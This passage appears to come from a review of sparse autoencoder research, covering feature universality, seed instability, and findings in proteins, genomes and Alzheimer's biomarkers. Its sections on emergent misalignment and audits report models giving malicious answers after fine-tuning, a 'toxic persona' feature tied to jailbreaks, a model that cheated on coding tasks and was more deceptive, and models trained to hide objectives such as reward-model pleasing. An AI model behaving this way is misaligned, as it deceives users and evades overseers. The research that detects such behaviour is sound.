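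Two features that are active on the same text may still do different things, as with the features for fur and dogs. Bricken and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.23 between the two Arabic features' effects on the logits. In a more extreme pair, the activations had a correlation of 0.98, but the logit effects were negatively correlated. Both features respond to "pone", an abbreviation for the journal *PLOS ONE* in citations, and both strongly promote the full stop that comes next. Their effects on all other tokens differ, but these effects are small. The researchers therefore multiplied each activation by the feature's effect on the token that actually followed. On this measure, features that were active together mostly helped to predict the same tokens.

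Bricken and colleagues called agreement between two models with the same design and data the "most minimal version of universality one could hope for". They also compared their features with those other researchers had described. They found counterparts for a German-text feature and for neurons in CLIP that respond to particular regions of the world, but nothing that clearly corresponded to CLIP's emotion neurons. These comparisons by eye are hard to evaluate because nobody counted how many descriptions in the literature had no counterpart.

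### From transformers to Mamba

In *Towards Universality*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025) also varied the architecture, comparing Pythia-160M, a transformer, with Mamba-130M, which has no attention mechanism. Mamba carries information forward in a running state that it updates at every token. They trained dictionaries of 24,576 features on the residual stream after each layer of both models. Then they used a million tokens of text to search all of Mamba's layers for the best match to each Pythia feature. For comparison, they repeated the search on a second Pythia model and on a second set of dictionaries for the first Pythia model.

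| Pythia's features compared with | Average best correlation |
|---|---|
| A second set of SAEs for the same model | 0.806 |
| SAEs for a Pythia model with another random seed | 0.725 |
| SAEs for Mamba | 0.681 |
| Random features, equally many and equally sparse | Below 0.196 |

The average for neurons was 0.291, against 0.078 for a random baseline. The two random baselines differ by much less than features and neurons do, so chance can't explain the advantage of features here.

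For more than 60% of features, the match in Mamba was within 0.05 of the match in the second Pythia model, so changing the architecture made little difference. Changing only the SAE's training, with the model kept the same, produced a shortfall from a perfect correlation of 0.194, about three fifths of the total shortfall of 0.319.

Mamba-130M has twice as many layers as Pythia-160M, and a feature's best match in the other model was usually at about the same relative depth. The search did not use depth, so the result is use-novel, and random matches would not produce it.

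The simplest features matched best. Those with correlations close to 1 mostly respond to a single token, and two models that read the same tokens are very likely to share such features. A pair of features for the phrase "more or less" had a correlation of 0.83, and a pair for the word "in" had 0.68 because one was about places and the other about both places and times. More complex features mostly had correlations between 0.3 and 0.8. Two features can share an abstract theme but respond most strongly to different examples of it, so Wang and colleagues could not tell whether a low correlation meant a different feature. They therefore could not identify any feature specific to one architecture.

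The 2020 claim covered circuits as well as features, and Wang and colleagues found evidence for similar circuits without using SAEs. When a text contains A followed by B, and A appears again, many language models predict B. Transformers do this with two attention heads, one of which passes on information about the previous token. The researchers replaced activations along selected paths in Mamba and found that it combines A and B in a similar way and stores the result in its running state, mainly in layer 17. The only difference is that Mamba stores the information one token late. They compared the two mechanisms by hand and have not measured how similar they are.

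### Similar spaces

In *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024) tested the weaker hypothesis that even if two dictionaries contain different features, the features may be arranged similarly, so that one space looks like a rotated copy of the other.

They first paired features by activation correlation and then compared the directions of the paired features in two ways. One method, SVCCA, discards the minor dimensions of each set of directions, finds the combinations of the remaining dimensions that correlate best between the two models, and averages those correlations. The other, representational similarity analysis (RSA), checks whether features that are far apart in one model are also far apart in the other. For a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and one of Gemma 2 9B, the results were:

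| | Paired by activation | Paired at random |
|---|---|---|
| SVCCA | 0.70 | 0.009 |
| RSA | 0.195 | 0.0004 |

Lan and colleagues pair features using only their activations and compute the scores using only the features' directions, so a high score was not guaranteed. They mention that a set of pairs with an average activation correlation of about 0.6 can have an SVCCA score of only 0.03.

However, they had filtered the pairs heavily. They removed features that respond to punctuation, spaces or padding, kept only pairs that shared a keyword among their top five tokens, and dropped cases where several features had the same partner. Typically about 20% of the pairs remained, but for two Llama models only 7% did, with an SVCCA score of 0.3. Filtering out the punctuation features raised the scores significantly. The result therefore describes the part of each dictionary that matches best. Even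 within that part, not every group of concepts matched. Features for emotions in two Pythia models scored 0.83, against 0.15 for shuffled pairs, but features for countries in two Gemma models scored 0.39 against 0.17, which could be chance.

Random pairing is also an easy baseline to beat, because any two systems that give related words similar vectors will arrange them similarly. Word embeddings did this long before SAEs. The scores are good evidence that different language models arrange concepts in similar ways, but they provide little evidence about whether a dictionary has divided the space into the right units.

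### One dictionary for several models

Researchers can avoid matching features by training a single dictionary on several models. Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025) did this for vision models in *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*. Their SAE takes in the activations of any one model and is trained to reconstruct those of all the others. The resulting dictionary had features for colours, textures, parts of objects and whole objects.

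This training rewards features that work for every model, so finding shared features is partly a result of the method. It is more informative to measure how much sharing reduces accuracy, and whether the models' features still match when training doesn't reward sharing.

In *SharedSAE*, Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) trained one dictionary for four language models of about a billion parameters each, from different families (Qwen3, Llama 3.2, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3). The models tokenize text differently, so the researchers split each text at points where all four had a token boundary. The shared dictionary explained 80.3% of the variance in the activations on average, compared with 83.1% for separate dictionaries and 76.0% for Thasarathan and colleagues' method on the same models.

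Ognev and colleagues selected the active features jointly across models during part of the training, but separately for each model in the main test. In that test, the activations of shared features were 1.8 times as strongly correlated across models as those of separately trained dictionaries matched after training. An earlier method, SPARC, produced higher correlations than theirs with joint selection but lower ones with separate selection, because its apparent agreement had come partly from selecting features jointly. They conclude only that a shared dictionary is possible for the models they tested.

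*One Adapter Pair per Model*, also from 2026, includes a test of its dictionary on OLMo, a model not used to train it. An adapter translates each model's activations into a common space, and a single dictionary then keeps the 32 most active features. On matching text, any two of the four models used in training shared about 24 of the 32 features, and pairs that included OLMo shared just as many. This shows that the dictionary works for a new model, but the translation into a common space may account for much of the agreement.

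### Two dictionaries for the same model

If a model has a fixed set of features and SAEs find them, two dictionaries for the same model should be almost identical. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs on the same activations in the same order and changed only the random seed. They then computed the best overall one-to-one pairing between the features of different SAEs, once using encoder weights and once using decoder directions. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time.

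Dictionaries of 131,072 features trained with different random seeds on an MLP layer of Llama 3 8B shared only about 30% of their features. Dictionaries of 32,768 features trained on Pythia-160M shared 42%. Across nine seeds for Pythia, about 35% of the features in a dictionary appeared in none of the other eight.

These results count against both Conjecture's reasoning of 2022 and the 2023 conjecture of "true features". Paulo and Belrose also found that the overlap shrank as dictionaries grew. Many unshared features were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activations well. A convincing description therefore isn't evidence that a feature will appear in another training run. Paulo and Belrose concluded that a dictionary is a useful way of dividing up the activations rather than a complete list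 of the features a model uses.

Their result looks hard to square with that of Wang and colleagues, who also compared dictionaries with different seeds for Pythia-160M.

| | Wang and colleagues | Paulo and Belrose |
|---|---|---|
| Result | Average best correlation of 0.806 | 42% of features shared |
| Part of the model | Residual stream | Output of one MLP layer |
| Dictionary | 24,576 features, L1 penalty | 32,768 features, TopK |
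| Basis of comparison | Activations | Encoder and decoder weights |
| Threshold for a match | None | 0.7, for both sets of weights |

The average correlation can be high even when many features match poorly. For example, if 60% of features had a perfect match and the other 40% had a correlation of 0.5, the average would be 0.8.

How often features reappear depends heavily on the type of SAE. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK dictionaries of 16,384 features on one layer of GPT-2. They checked how often each feature reappeared, again with a cosine threshold of 0.7, and called it stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%. They also tested other types of SAE, including JumpReLU, which learns a separate activation threshold for each feature.

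| Type (about 60 active features per token) | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 penalty | 83% | 81% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 88% | 62% | 3% |
| TopK | 89% | 52% | 10% |

Dictionaries trained with an L1 penalty agree much more but reconstruct activations less well. Their higher agreement helps explain why earlier researchers were optimistic. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) reports that training was robust to the seed, and Paulo and Belrose cite earlier figures of over 90% shared features for GPT-2. Those dictionaries were smaller and did not use TopK. Longer training helps only up to a point. In Gerasimov and colleagues' main setting, about 8% of features were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

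Researchers use many rules to match features, and *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026) lists several, from pairing the nearest directions to comparing whole spaces. Requiring each feature to have its own partner seems to matter little, since Paulo and Belrose got almost the same matches without that requirement, as did Gerasimov and colleagues. The threshold for a match matters more, because features that count as stable under a loose threshold can count as unstable under a stricter one.

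Dictionary size affects the percentage of shared features partly because larger dictionaries contain more rare features. Paulo and Belrose found that the most frequently active features tended to be shared by all nine dictionaries and the rarest tended not to be shared, though there were many exceptions. As dictionaries grow, the percentage can therefore fall while the number of shared features rises. For example, 42% of 32,768 features is about 13,800, and 30% of 131,072 is about 39,300, although these figures come from different models.

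Finally, two dictionaries can cover the same space without sharing any features. Suppose a model uses every direction in a plane. One SAE has features at 0°, 120° and 240°, and another has features at 60°, 180° and 300°. Each can reconstruct any point in the plane exactly with at most two active features. But the closest directions in the two dictionaries are 60° apart, with a cosine similarity of 0.5, so the dictionaries share no features by Paulo and Belrose's rule.

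Gerasimov and colleagues found evidence of this in GPT-2. The unstable features rarely reappeared individually, but as a group they filled much the same subspace in every run. The researchers reproduced the effect with artificial data in 32 dimensions, where 80 features pointed in unrelated directions and 20 lay in a single plane. The 80 unrelated features reappeared almost every time, while those in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. Li and colleagues had described the same pattern in the neurons of image networks in 2015. This pattern also explains how Lan and colleagues could find similar spaces in different models even though individual features often fail to reappear in the same model.

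The unstable features also have less effect on the model. Because they are active less often, Gerasimov and colleagues removed four of them for every stable feature, yet removing the unstable ones still did much less damage to the reconstruction and to the model's predictions. Many unstable features respond to fragments of words, and the word "substring" appears in 39% of their descriptions, compared with 11% for stable features. Two dictionaries can therefore work about equally well even when their unstable features differ. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) likewise warns that similar functional behaviour does not guarantee reproducible features.

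### Shared data as a rival explanation

Bricken and colleagues thought universality could be significant evidence that features are "real", or at least reproducible. Stable features are reproducible, and their stability largely disappears when researchers train the same SAEs on a randomly initialized GPT-2, so it depends on something the model has learned. But two models can learn the same thing from the same text without using the SAE's features as units in their computation.

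If SAEs only pick up clusters of similar text, dictionaries for two models trained on the same data should still match, because similar passages produce similar activations in both. This view would therefore predict the 2023 result and most of Wang and colleagues' result, since Pythia and Mamba were trained on the same collection of text, the Pile. Ognev and colleagues used models from four developers, but all were trained on large collections of text that probably overlap a good deal.

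Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, remove one part of this explanation. They assume that a model builds its activations from a fixed set of "atomic" features, and prove that an SAE with suitable sparsity should recover the most common features first, and more features as the SAE grows. Dictionaries trained on different text should therefore share the features that occur often in both texts, and many features of a small dictionary should reappear in every larger one.

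Peng and colleagues tested this on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single vector. Pairs of dictionaries trained on different collections of text shared between 26% and 59% of their features. For principal components, the figure was mostly 0% and never above 15%. About 70% of the features in dictionaries of roughly 4,000 features had matches in all five larger sizes, up to 131,072. The predictions were published together with the results, so they are not dated forecasts. But they follow from stated assumptions and go against the common view that features become ever narrower as dictionaries grow.

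The 70% is consistent with Paulo and Belrose's result. They measured what share of a large dictionary's features reappear in another large dictionary, while Peng and colleagues measured what share of a small dictionary's features reappear in larger ones, and small dictionaries contain mostly common features. The experiment with different texts shows that shared training data isn't the only reason dictionaries have similar features. It can't show whether this is also true of models, because each comparison used two dictionaries for one model.

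To rule out shared training data as the reason two models have similar features, researchers would need to compare models trained on separate texts. Ideally, they would compare several pairs with different amounts of overlap to see whether the similarity falls as the overlap does. They would also need a baseline without a language model, such as a dictionary trained on counts of which words occur near each other. If the two models' features resemble each other no more than they resemble the baseline's, the text alone explains the similarity. Researchers would also have to steer the matched features and check that the effects agree, because two features can have matching activations for the reason Olah and colleagues gave in 2020.

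Zhou and Salhan (2025), in *Linguistic Universals*, proposed a comparison that meets the first of these conditions. They plan to use Goldfish, a set of small models with the same design, each trained on a single language. Models for different languages share no vocabulary and no training text. The researchers would give the models translations of the same sentences and match features by their activations across sentences. They expect features for punctuation, numerals and similar elements to appear in every model, and related languages to share more features than unrelated ones. Both expectations are dated forecasts, written before the researchers had any results.

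One of the planned baselines will not work as described. Shuffling the order of the features before matching would not change the score, because the matching algorithm undoes any reordering. Another baseline, shuffling the sentences, removes the shared meaning and would show how much similarity arises by chance. The forecast about punctuation and numerals is also too easy to confirm, because these occur in almost any written language and even a method that merely sorted text would find them. Features for negation or sarcasm would be a harder test, since languages express them in very different ways.

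## Discoveries of 2025 and 2026 that were checked by other means

Some features have led researchers to facts they were not looking for, which could then be tested by a separate method. An early example was a feature for base64-encoded ASCII text, which researchers could check by decoding the strings. Since late 2024, researchers have reported similar findings about proteins, genomes, misbehaving language models and Alzheimer's disease. Confirming a finding shows that the dictionary was useful for discovering it, but most of these checks did not test whether the model computes with the dictionary's features.

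### A toxic persona in GPT-4o

In early 2025, Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on insecure code and found that it began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. They called this emergent misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) produced the same effect by training on wrong advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. After training on bad car advice, GPT-4o answered a request for quick ways to make money with ideas such as robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme.

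The researchers wanted to know what connects bad car advice with bank robbery inside the model. They trained an SAE with 2.1 million features on GPT-4o's middle layer, using text from the model's original training because they expected the relevant representations to form at that stage. Then they searched the dictionary:

1. They gave 44 test questions to the model before and after the harmful training, and ranked the features by how much their average activation had risen.
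2. They steered the original model with each of the top 1,000 features and kept the ten that caused the most misalignment while leaving at most 10% of answers incoherent.
3. They looked at the text that activates those ten.

The feature ranked tenth in the first step had the strongest effect. In ordinary text, it is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. In chats, it is active on jailbreaks, prompts that try to get around a model's safety training, when they ask the model to play a persona. Wang and colleagues named it the "toxic persona" feature. Turning it up made the original GPT-4o answer like a comically evil character, and turning it down suppressed misalignment in the models trained on bad data. Several of the other nine features respond to sarcasm, including long passages of sarcastic bad advice.

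The team had expected a comparison of activations to turn up relevant concepts but had not said which ones, so the persona counts as an unanticipated finding. Some of the evidence for it doesn't depend on the dictionary. The researchers also rewarded o3-mini, a model that writes out its reasoning before answering, for giving wrong advice. A "bad boy persona" or "AntiGPT" sometimes appeared in its reasoning, and such personas were much more common there than in the reasoning of models rewarded for correct advice. This supports the persona explanation, but it also means someone could have found that explanation by reading the model's reasoning.

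The steering results are somewhat weaker evidence because the researchers measured them on the same 44 questions they had used to choose the features. Even if none of 1,000 features had any effect, the best one would typically score about three standard deviations above average by chance. Models not used in the ranking provide better evidence. The researchers ranked the features using nine models trained on obviously wrong answers, but the rise in the toxic persona feature also separated aligned from misaligned models without error when they included models trained on subtly wrong answers and on correct ones.

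In a further experiment, the researchers mixed good and bad examples in different proportions. To their surprise, the feature's activation rose substantially when only 5% of the examples were bad, even though the models still gave no misaligned answers on the main misalignment test. Misaligned answers appeared at 25% bad examples for health advice and 75% for code. The researchers suggest using such features as an early warning, though a warning at 5% would have flagged models that passed the test. A warning would have been justified for another model, which had learned to cheat on coding tasks. The feature was also more active in that model, which scored 0% on the main misalignment test but was more deceptive in other tests.

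Wang and colleagues point out that this was a fairly easy case, because they already knew about the misbehaviour and had questions that brought it out. When they ranked features on the training examples alone, without the 44 questions, the toxic persona feature and three sarcasm features were still among the top 100. They don't know how well anyone could confirm a feature's effect without already knowing which misbehaviour to test for. They also report that SAEs helped them progress faster than simpler methods for finding directions, but they did not measure this.

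Fourteen months later, *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison on four open-weight models and confirmed the finding. Harmful training again strengthened features for jailbreak personas, sarcasm, deception and manipulation, and weakened features related to safety and the assistant's identity. Steering with single features caused an aligned model to give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time, and returned misaligned models almost to normal.

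Wang and colleagues had proposed that models learn such personas from their original training text and that harmful training then amplifies them. To look for the source, Vetter and colleagues traced the features to documents in a sample of one million web pages and found recurring stories about villains and domination. This fits the proposal, but one would expect a feature for villainous speech to lead to text about villains anyway. A stronger test would be to retrain the model without such text and see whether training it on bad advice still makes it malicious.

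### Audits of models with hidden objectives

In March 2025, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to do whatever it believed reward models would rate highly, including things they rate highly by mistake. Reward models are systems that score a language model's answers during training. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. Three found it using methods that included SAEs, attempts to provoke revealing behaviour and searches of the training data. The fourth team, which could only send the model prompts, did not find it.

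Anthropic had put the objective in the model, so the correct answer was known. But the fourth team lacked the model's weights and training data as well as a dictionary, so its failure can't show how much the dictionaries contributed.

*AuditBench* (2026) compares tools on a larger scale, using 56 language models. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a secret loyalty to a country, that it does not reveal when asked directly. An AI agent investigated the models with different sets of tools. Tools that examine a model's internals sometimes helped, but the agent did best with tools that only send prompts, especially those that use other models to write varied prompts. Models that had acquired their behaviour from synthetic documents were easier to audit than those trained on demonstrations. An audit of a single model, like the one in 2025, therefore can't establish how well a tool works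 in general.

### Missing labels in a protein database

In biology, features can also be checked against databases of what is already known about many proteins and genomes. Simon and Zou (2024), in *InterPLM*, trained SAEs on ESM-2, a model that reads proteins as sequences of amino acids. Each of the model's six layers has 320 neurons, and each SAE had 10,240 features. They compared the features with Swiss-Prot, a database with labels for binding sites, structural motifs and other parts of proteins.

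The researchers used 25,000 proteins to match features with labels and another 25,000 to check the matches. In the best layer, 2,548 features matched a label in both sets, while no layer had more than 46 neurons that did. The researchers also trained dictionaries on a copy of ESM-2 with shuffled weights. Hundreds of the resulting features matched single amino acids, but none matched a Swiss-Prot concept. This test was harder to pass than the 2023 test with a shuffled language model, because most of the protein labels concern structure and function, which a feature for a single amino acid can't capture.

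Some feature activations looked like errors only because the protein database Swiss-Prot was missing labels. One feature activates on a single amino acid in a short motif called the Nudix box. All but one of the proteins that strongly activated it had a Nudix label in Swiss-Prot, and Simon and Zou found a Nudix motif listed for the remaining protein in InterPro, another database. A second feature led them to a protein with no label for a peptidase S1 domain, a region found in certain protein-cutting enzymes, and InterPro listed that domain too. They used a third feature to propose new binding sites in bacterial enzymes, but noted that these still needed validation.

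The two confirmed cases are use-novel because neither the SAE's training nor the Swiss-Prot comparison used InterPro. But they are modest discoveries, since biologists had already recorded both facts and comparing the two databases directly would have revealed the same gaps. The InterPro check confirmed only that the motif occurs somewhere in the protein, not that it occurs where the feature is active. The researchers had hoped features might reveal unrecognized patterns but made no specific forecast. They report examples but no success rate, so it is unclear how often an activation on an unlabelled protein indicates a missing label.

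### A virus feature in a genome model

Evo 2, a model from the Arc Institute, reads DNA one letter at a time. In February 2025, Goodfire's *Interpreting Evo 2* described features for genes, for several kinds of RNA, and for the helices and sheets that proteins fold into. The researchers found many of these features by comparing DNA that contains a known concept with DNA that doesn't, so the match between those features and their labels is partly a result of the search method.

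Feature 19746 is active on prophages, the DNA of viruses that have inserted themselves into a bacterium's genome. Less expectedly, it is also active on CRISPR spacers, short pieces of viral DNA that bacteria keep between repeated sequences as a record of past infections. To test whether Evo 2 had simply memorized viral sequences, the researchers scrambled the spacers, and the feature was still active. They concluded that the model associates spacers with viruses. The result is evidence against memorization, but the feature might be responding to the regular layout of repeats and spacers, whatever the spacers contain.

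An outside group later tested the feature on genomes of its own choosing. Lindsey, Pershing and colleagues (2026), in *LAMBDA*, used 80 bacterial genomes with 386 verified prophages. In some genomes, the feature was active almost only on prophages. In others, it was active at a low level throughout, or in places that had nothing to do with them. The researchers scored each method with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect detection and 0 for chance:

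| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Feature 19746 | 0.636 |
| Classifier trained on Evo 2's activations | 0.680 |
| geNomad, an existing tool for finding viral DNA | about 0.79 |

The feature clearly carries information about prophages in genomes its discoverers did not select. But the label "prophage feature" fits it better in some bacteria than others, which the original examples had not shown.

The Evo 2 researchers had also seen the feature activate in regions that contained genes typical of prophages but that geNomad had not labelled as viral. They suggested that features could help complete genome annotations. The study by Lindsey and colleagues gives a rough idea of how often such leads are correct. The DNA models in that study flagged 305 regions outside the known prophages. The researchers reviewed all of them by hand and judged 22 likely to be viral and 92 possibly viral. The other 191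 had only weak signs of a virus, looked like other kinds of mobile DNA or were unlikely to be viral. These regions came from many models, not from feature 19746 alone. Still, only 7% were likely discoveries, so a few good examples can't show that most such leads are correct.

### DNA fragments and Alzheimer's disease

The most ambitious claim of this kind comes from Goodfire's 2026 paper *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers*. The paper analyzes Pleiades, a model built by Prima Mente that processes DNA fragments from blood along with their methylation (chemical marks that help control genes). Prima Mente had trained a classifier on the model's activations to recognize Alzheimer's disease, using data from 81 people, about half of whom had a diagnosis. Goodfire wanted to know which properties of the DNA the classifier relied on.

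The researchers expected methylation to matter most, since earlier studies had linked it to the disease. They mention this expectation in the same report as the result, so it is not a dated forecast, but it went against what they found. They used several methods, and the SAE contributed only one step:

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Small classifiers trained to read known properties from the activations | Both methylation and fragment length are easy to read |
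| SAE, combined with an estimate of each feature's influence on the diagnosis | Nine features account for most of the performance, and all of them track fragment length |
| Principal component analysis | Fragment lengths lie along a smooth, U-shaped curve |
| Simple statistical model that uses only fragment lengths | It distinguishes patients from healthy people in a new group |

The first method could not have singled out length, because a model can represent a property that the classifier does not use. The second method did single it out, although the same estimate of influence might have worked with directions from a simpler method. The nine features for one quantity also fit the idea that an SAE covers a continuous curve with many separate features.

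The last step comes closest to an independent check. The simple model doesn't need Pleiades or the dictionary to classify a person, although the researchers based some of its length ranges on the curve they had found in Pleiades. They calculated seven length statistics for each of 354 DNA regions, or 2,478 measures, and kept the 11 that were consistently useful when they repeatedly resampled the 81 people. With so many measures, about 124 would pass a 5% significance test by chance, and resampling the same people can't remove a chance pattern in that group. The case therefore depends on the results for 25 people from a separate study.

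The researchers evaluated the results by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen patient gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy person, which is 0.5 for guessing.

| Measures used | AUROC in the new group | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56–0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29–0.79 |
| Cell types the fragments came from | 0.54 | 0.31–0.78 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66–0.97 |

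Fragment length did better than chance, but with only 25 people, the intervals are too wide to establish that it works better than methylation. Goodfire also warns that length might reflect something other than the disease, such as how the samples were collected. The two groups differed in sample collection, which makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out. The combined test did no better than chance on data from people with Parkinson's disease (0.51), which suggests that it doesn't simply detect any brain disease.

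Goodfire's *Life Sciences* page calls the result "the first major finding in the natural sciences" to come from reverse-engineering a model of this type, but its research report calls it an early proof of concept, with tests on larger groups under way. Cancer researchers already used fragment length, so someone could have tried it for Alzheimer's disease without an SAE. The SAE gave Goodfire a reason to try it first, and Goodfire presents the method as a way to choose among many hypotheses.

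### Known and unknown concepts

In many tests, SAEs do worse than simple methods at detecting a concept or steering a model towards it. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that the researcher starts with the concept in these tests, and that SAEs are better suited to questions whose answer is a concept. The concepts they call unknown can be familiar ones whose relevance to the question isn't yet known. An editor knows what surprise is, for example, but may not know that headlines expressing surprise get more clicks.

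They give two reasons for the difference. First, an SAE loses some information when it reconstructs the activations, so a detector trained on the original activations has an advantage, but a dictionary also provides a list of candidate concepts, which the activations alone do not. Second, errors matter less in discovery. A feature that misses half the headlines expressing surprise is a poor detector, but it can still suggest surprise as an explanation. A researcher can then test that idea by labeling the headlines directly, without using the feature again.

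One of their examples is Anthropic's 2025 work on how Claude writes rhymes, which used a close relative of the SAE. When the first line of a couplet ended in "grab it", a feature for "rabbit" was active before the model began the second line, which ended in that word. This suggested that the model had planned the rhyme, and the researchers confirmed it by intervening on the model. Unlike the checks in most of the biological cases, this one tested what the model does with the feature.

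The best measurements come from automated hypothesis generation. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025) started with texts and an outcome for each, such as headlines and the clicks they received. They trained an SAE on vectors representing whole texts, selected the features that best predicted the outcome, and had a language model describe each one. A description such as "asks a question directly to the reader" became a hypothesis about what affects clicks.

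A feature may predict clicks while its description does not, so the researchers proved a limit on how much can be lost. Let *Z* record whether a feature is active on a text, and *Ẑ* whether the text fits the description. Let *S* be the difference in the average outcome between texts with and without the property. For outcomes between 0 and 1,

$$|S(\hat{Z}) - S(Z)| \le \frac{1-\min(\text{recall},\ \text{precision})}{\min(\Pr[\hat{Z}=0],\ \Pr[Z=0])}$$

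Precision is how often the feature is active when the description fits, and recall is how often the description fits when the feature is active. Suppose both are 0.9, the feature and the concept are each absent from 95% of texts, and the feature shifts the outcome by 0.20. The described concept's shift can then differ from the feature's by at most 0.1/0.95, or about 0.105, so it must be at least 0.095. If precision and recall fall to 0.8, the limit rises to about 0.21, which is more than the feature's shift, so the concept may not shift the outcome at all. The descriptions therefore still need testing on new texts.

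Movva and colleagues ran that test on texts they had not used to train the SAE or choose the features. They generated 20 hypotheses for each dataset. To correct for the number of tests, they counted a hypothesis as significant only if its p-value was below 0.05/20 = 0.0025.

| Dataset | Significant hypotheses with SAE | Best of three other methods |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks on headlines | 15 of 20 | 5 |
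| Ratings in restaurant reviews | 15 of 20 | 12 |
| Party of speakers in the US Congress | 15 of 20 | 10 |

The advantage was large for headlines but small for restaurant reviews. Other researchers had already studied the headlines with a language model and proposed five hypotheses, but all 15 new ones remained significant after controlling for those five. Readers had seen randomly assigned headlines for the same article, which rules out differences between articles as an explanation. But two headlines can differ in several ways, so the results don't prove that surprise itself causes clicks.

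The researchers did not predict which hypotheses would succeed, but they recorded each one before testing it on new texts. This makes hypothesis generation the most systematic evidence that SAEs are good at discovery. It is weak evidence for superposition, because the conclusions are about headlines and speeches and would be just as true if the SAE had only grouped similar texts. Sparsity seems to help, since selecting dimensions of the original text vectors, without an SAE, gave worse hypotheses.

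The same approach can compare AI models by their answers. *Towards data-centric interpretability with sparse autoencoders* reports that Grok 4 is more careful than other leading models to state its assumptions. Anyone can check this finding by counting stated assumptions in a new set of answers.

Peng and colleagues proposed their distinction after seeing both the good and the bad results, so its fit with those results is accommodation. They also accept that SAEs may prove useful for known concepts, and that some researchers consider problems involving known concepts more important. If the distinction is right, SAEs should do well at finding hidden behaviours, since an auditor doesn't know what to look for. The results of *AuditBench* count somewhat against this, because the agent did best without examining the models' internals. But those results concern interpretability tools in general,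 and other ways of using dictionaries might work better.

### Features that nobody reports

All these projects had many features to choose from, so some would look striking by chance. Even if none of the 2.1 million features in OpenAI's dictionary had any real connection with an outcome, about 105,000 would pass a 5% significance test. The correction that Movva and colleagues used would require a p-value below about 0.00000002 for each feature. Making a short list of features and testing them on new data is usually more practical.

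Researchers have even more candidates to consider when they read individual conversations. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that a short transcript can produce thousands to millions of feature activations, many of them "boring" ones about syntax or particular words. If 100 features are active on each token, a 500-token answer has 50,000 activations, and someone looking for signs of deception can easily find a few that seem to fit.

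The researchers tried averaging the activations over a whole turn of conversation before training the SAE, which would leave about 100 active features in this example. When a model wrongly said that 95 was the highest number below 100 without a 9, the most active feature concerned incorrect answers to number puzzles. An AI judge preferred the averaged features as descriptions of a turn 77% of the time. But with those features it picked the right turn out of ten only 74% of the time, compared with 95% for ordinary features, which often contain exact phrases.

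*Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) proposes a statistical remedy for the social sciences. The SAE is trained on a separate body of text, so the list of candidate concepts is fixed before anyone looks at the data under study. Researchers then evaluate the concepts with formal tests designed for large numbers of hypotheses.

No correction can account for choices that researchers don't report. Goodfire discloses that it concentrated on layer 26 of Evo 2 because the biological features there looked most interesting at first inspection. This is a sensible way to find good features, but those features are a poor guide to what a typical layer contains. Projects in which a dictionary led to no useful hypothesis, or to a false one, are also less likely to be published.

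Researchers could measure the success rate directly. For the protein features, they could take a random sample of strong activations on unlabelled proteins and count how many InterPro confirms. The review of all 305 candidate regions in *LAMBDA* shows that this is feasible even when people have to judge every case by hand.

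## Failed forecasts and control experiments

Researchers seldom write up a dictionary that led nowhere, but several of their expectations about SAEs failed in public. Six stand out:

| Expectation | In print | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Training a model to keep most neurons inactive might give it clean neurons | 2022 | The neurons stayed polysemantic |
| Beyond the right size, a larger dictionary would learn nothing new | 2022 | Nobody has found such a size |
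| Sufficiently large dictionaries for one model would agree | 2022 | Two for Llama 3 8B shared about 30% of their features |
| The next main obstacle would be engineering, not science | 2023 | Absorption and unstable features raised questions that computing power alone did not settle |
| Detectors built from a few features would carry over better to new kinds of text | 2025, with the result | They carried over worse |
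| Such detectors would help when data are scarce or noisy | 2025, with the result | No consistent gain |

The forecasts of 2022 and 2023 have clear publication dates but are vague. The researchers behind the 2025 tests published their expectations together with the results, so nobody else could have held them to those expectations. Their accounts are still credible, because people have little reason to invent a prediction that failed. Both tests also measured whether SAEs help with a job that people want done anyway.

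### Why a few features should make a good detector

A dense probe is a classifier that weights every entry of the activation vector, while a sparse SAE probe uses only a few features from a dictionary, sometimes just one. The dense probe should perform better with plenty of clean examples, so researchers hoped SAE probes would have an advantage in harder conditions.

Activation vectors in Gemma 2 9B have 3,584 entries, so a dense probe can almost always fit 100 labelled examples perfectly, even if the labels were decided by coin tosses. A probe that predicts "yes" whenever one chosen feature is active is much more constrained. In a dictionary of 131,072 (2¹⁷) features, the chance that any of them matches 100 coin-toss labels is at most 2¹⁷/2¹⁰⁰, or less than 1 in 10²⁴. If a single feature fits all 100 examples, it has very probably captured something real. For the same reason, a single-feature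 probe can't memorize wrong labels as a dense probe can.

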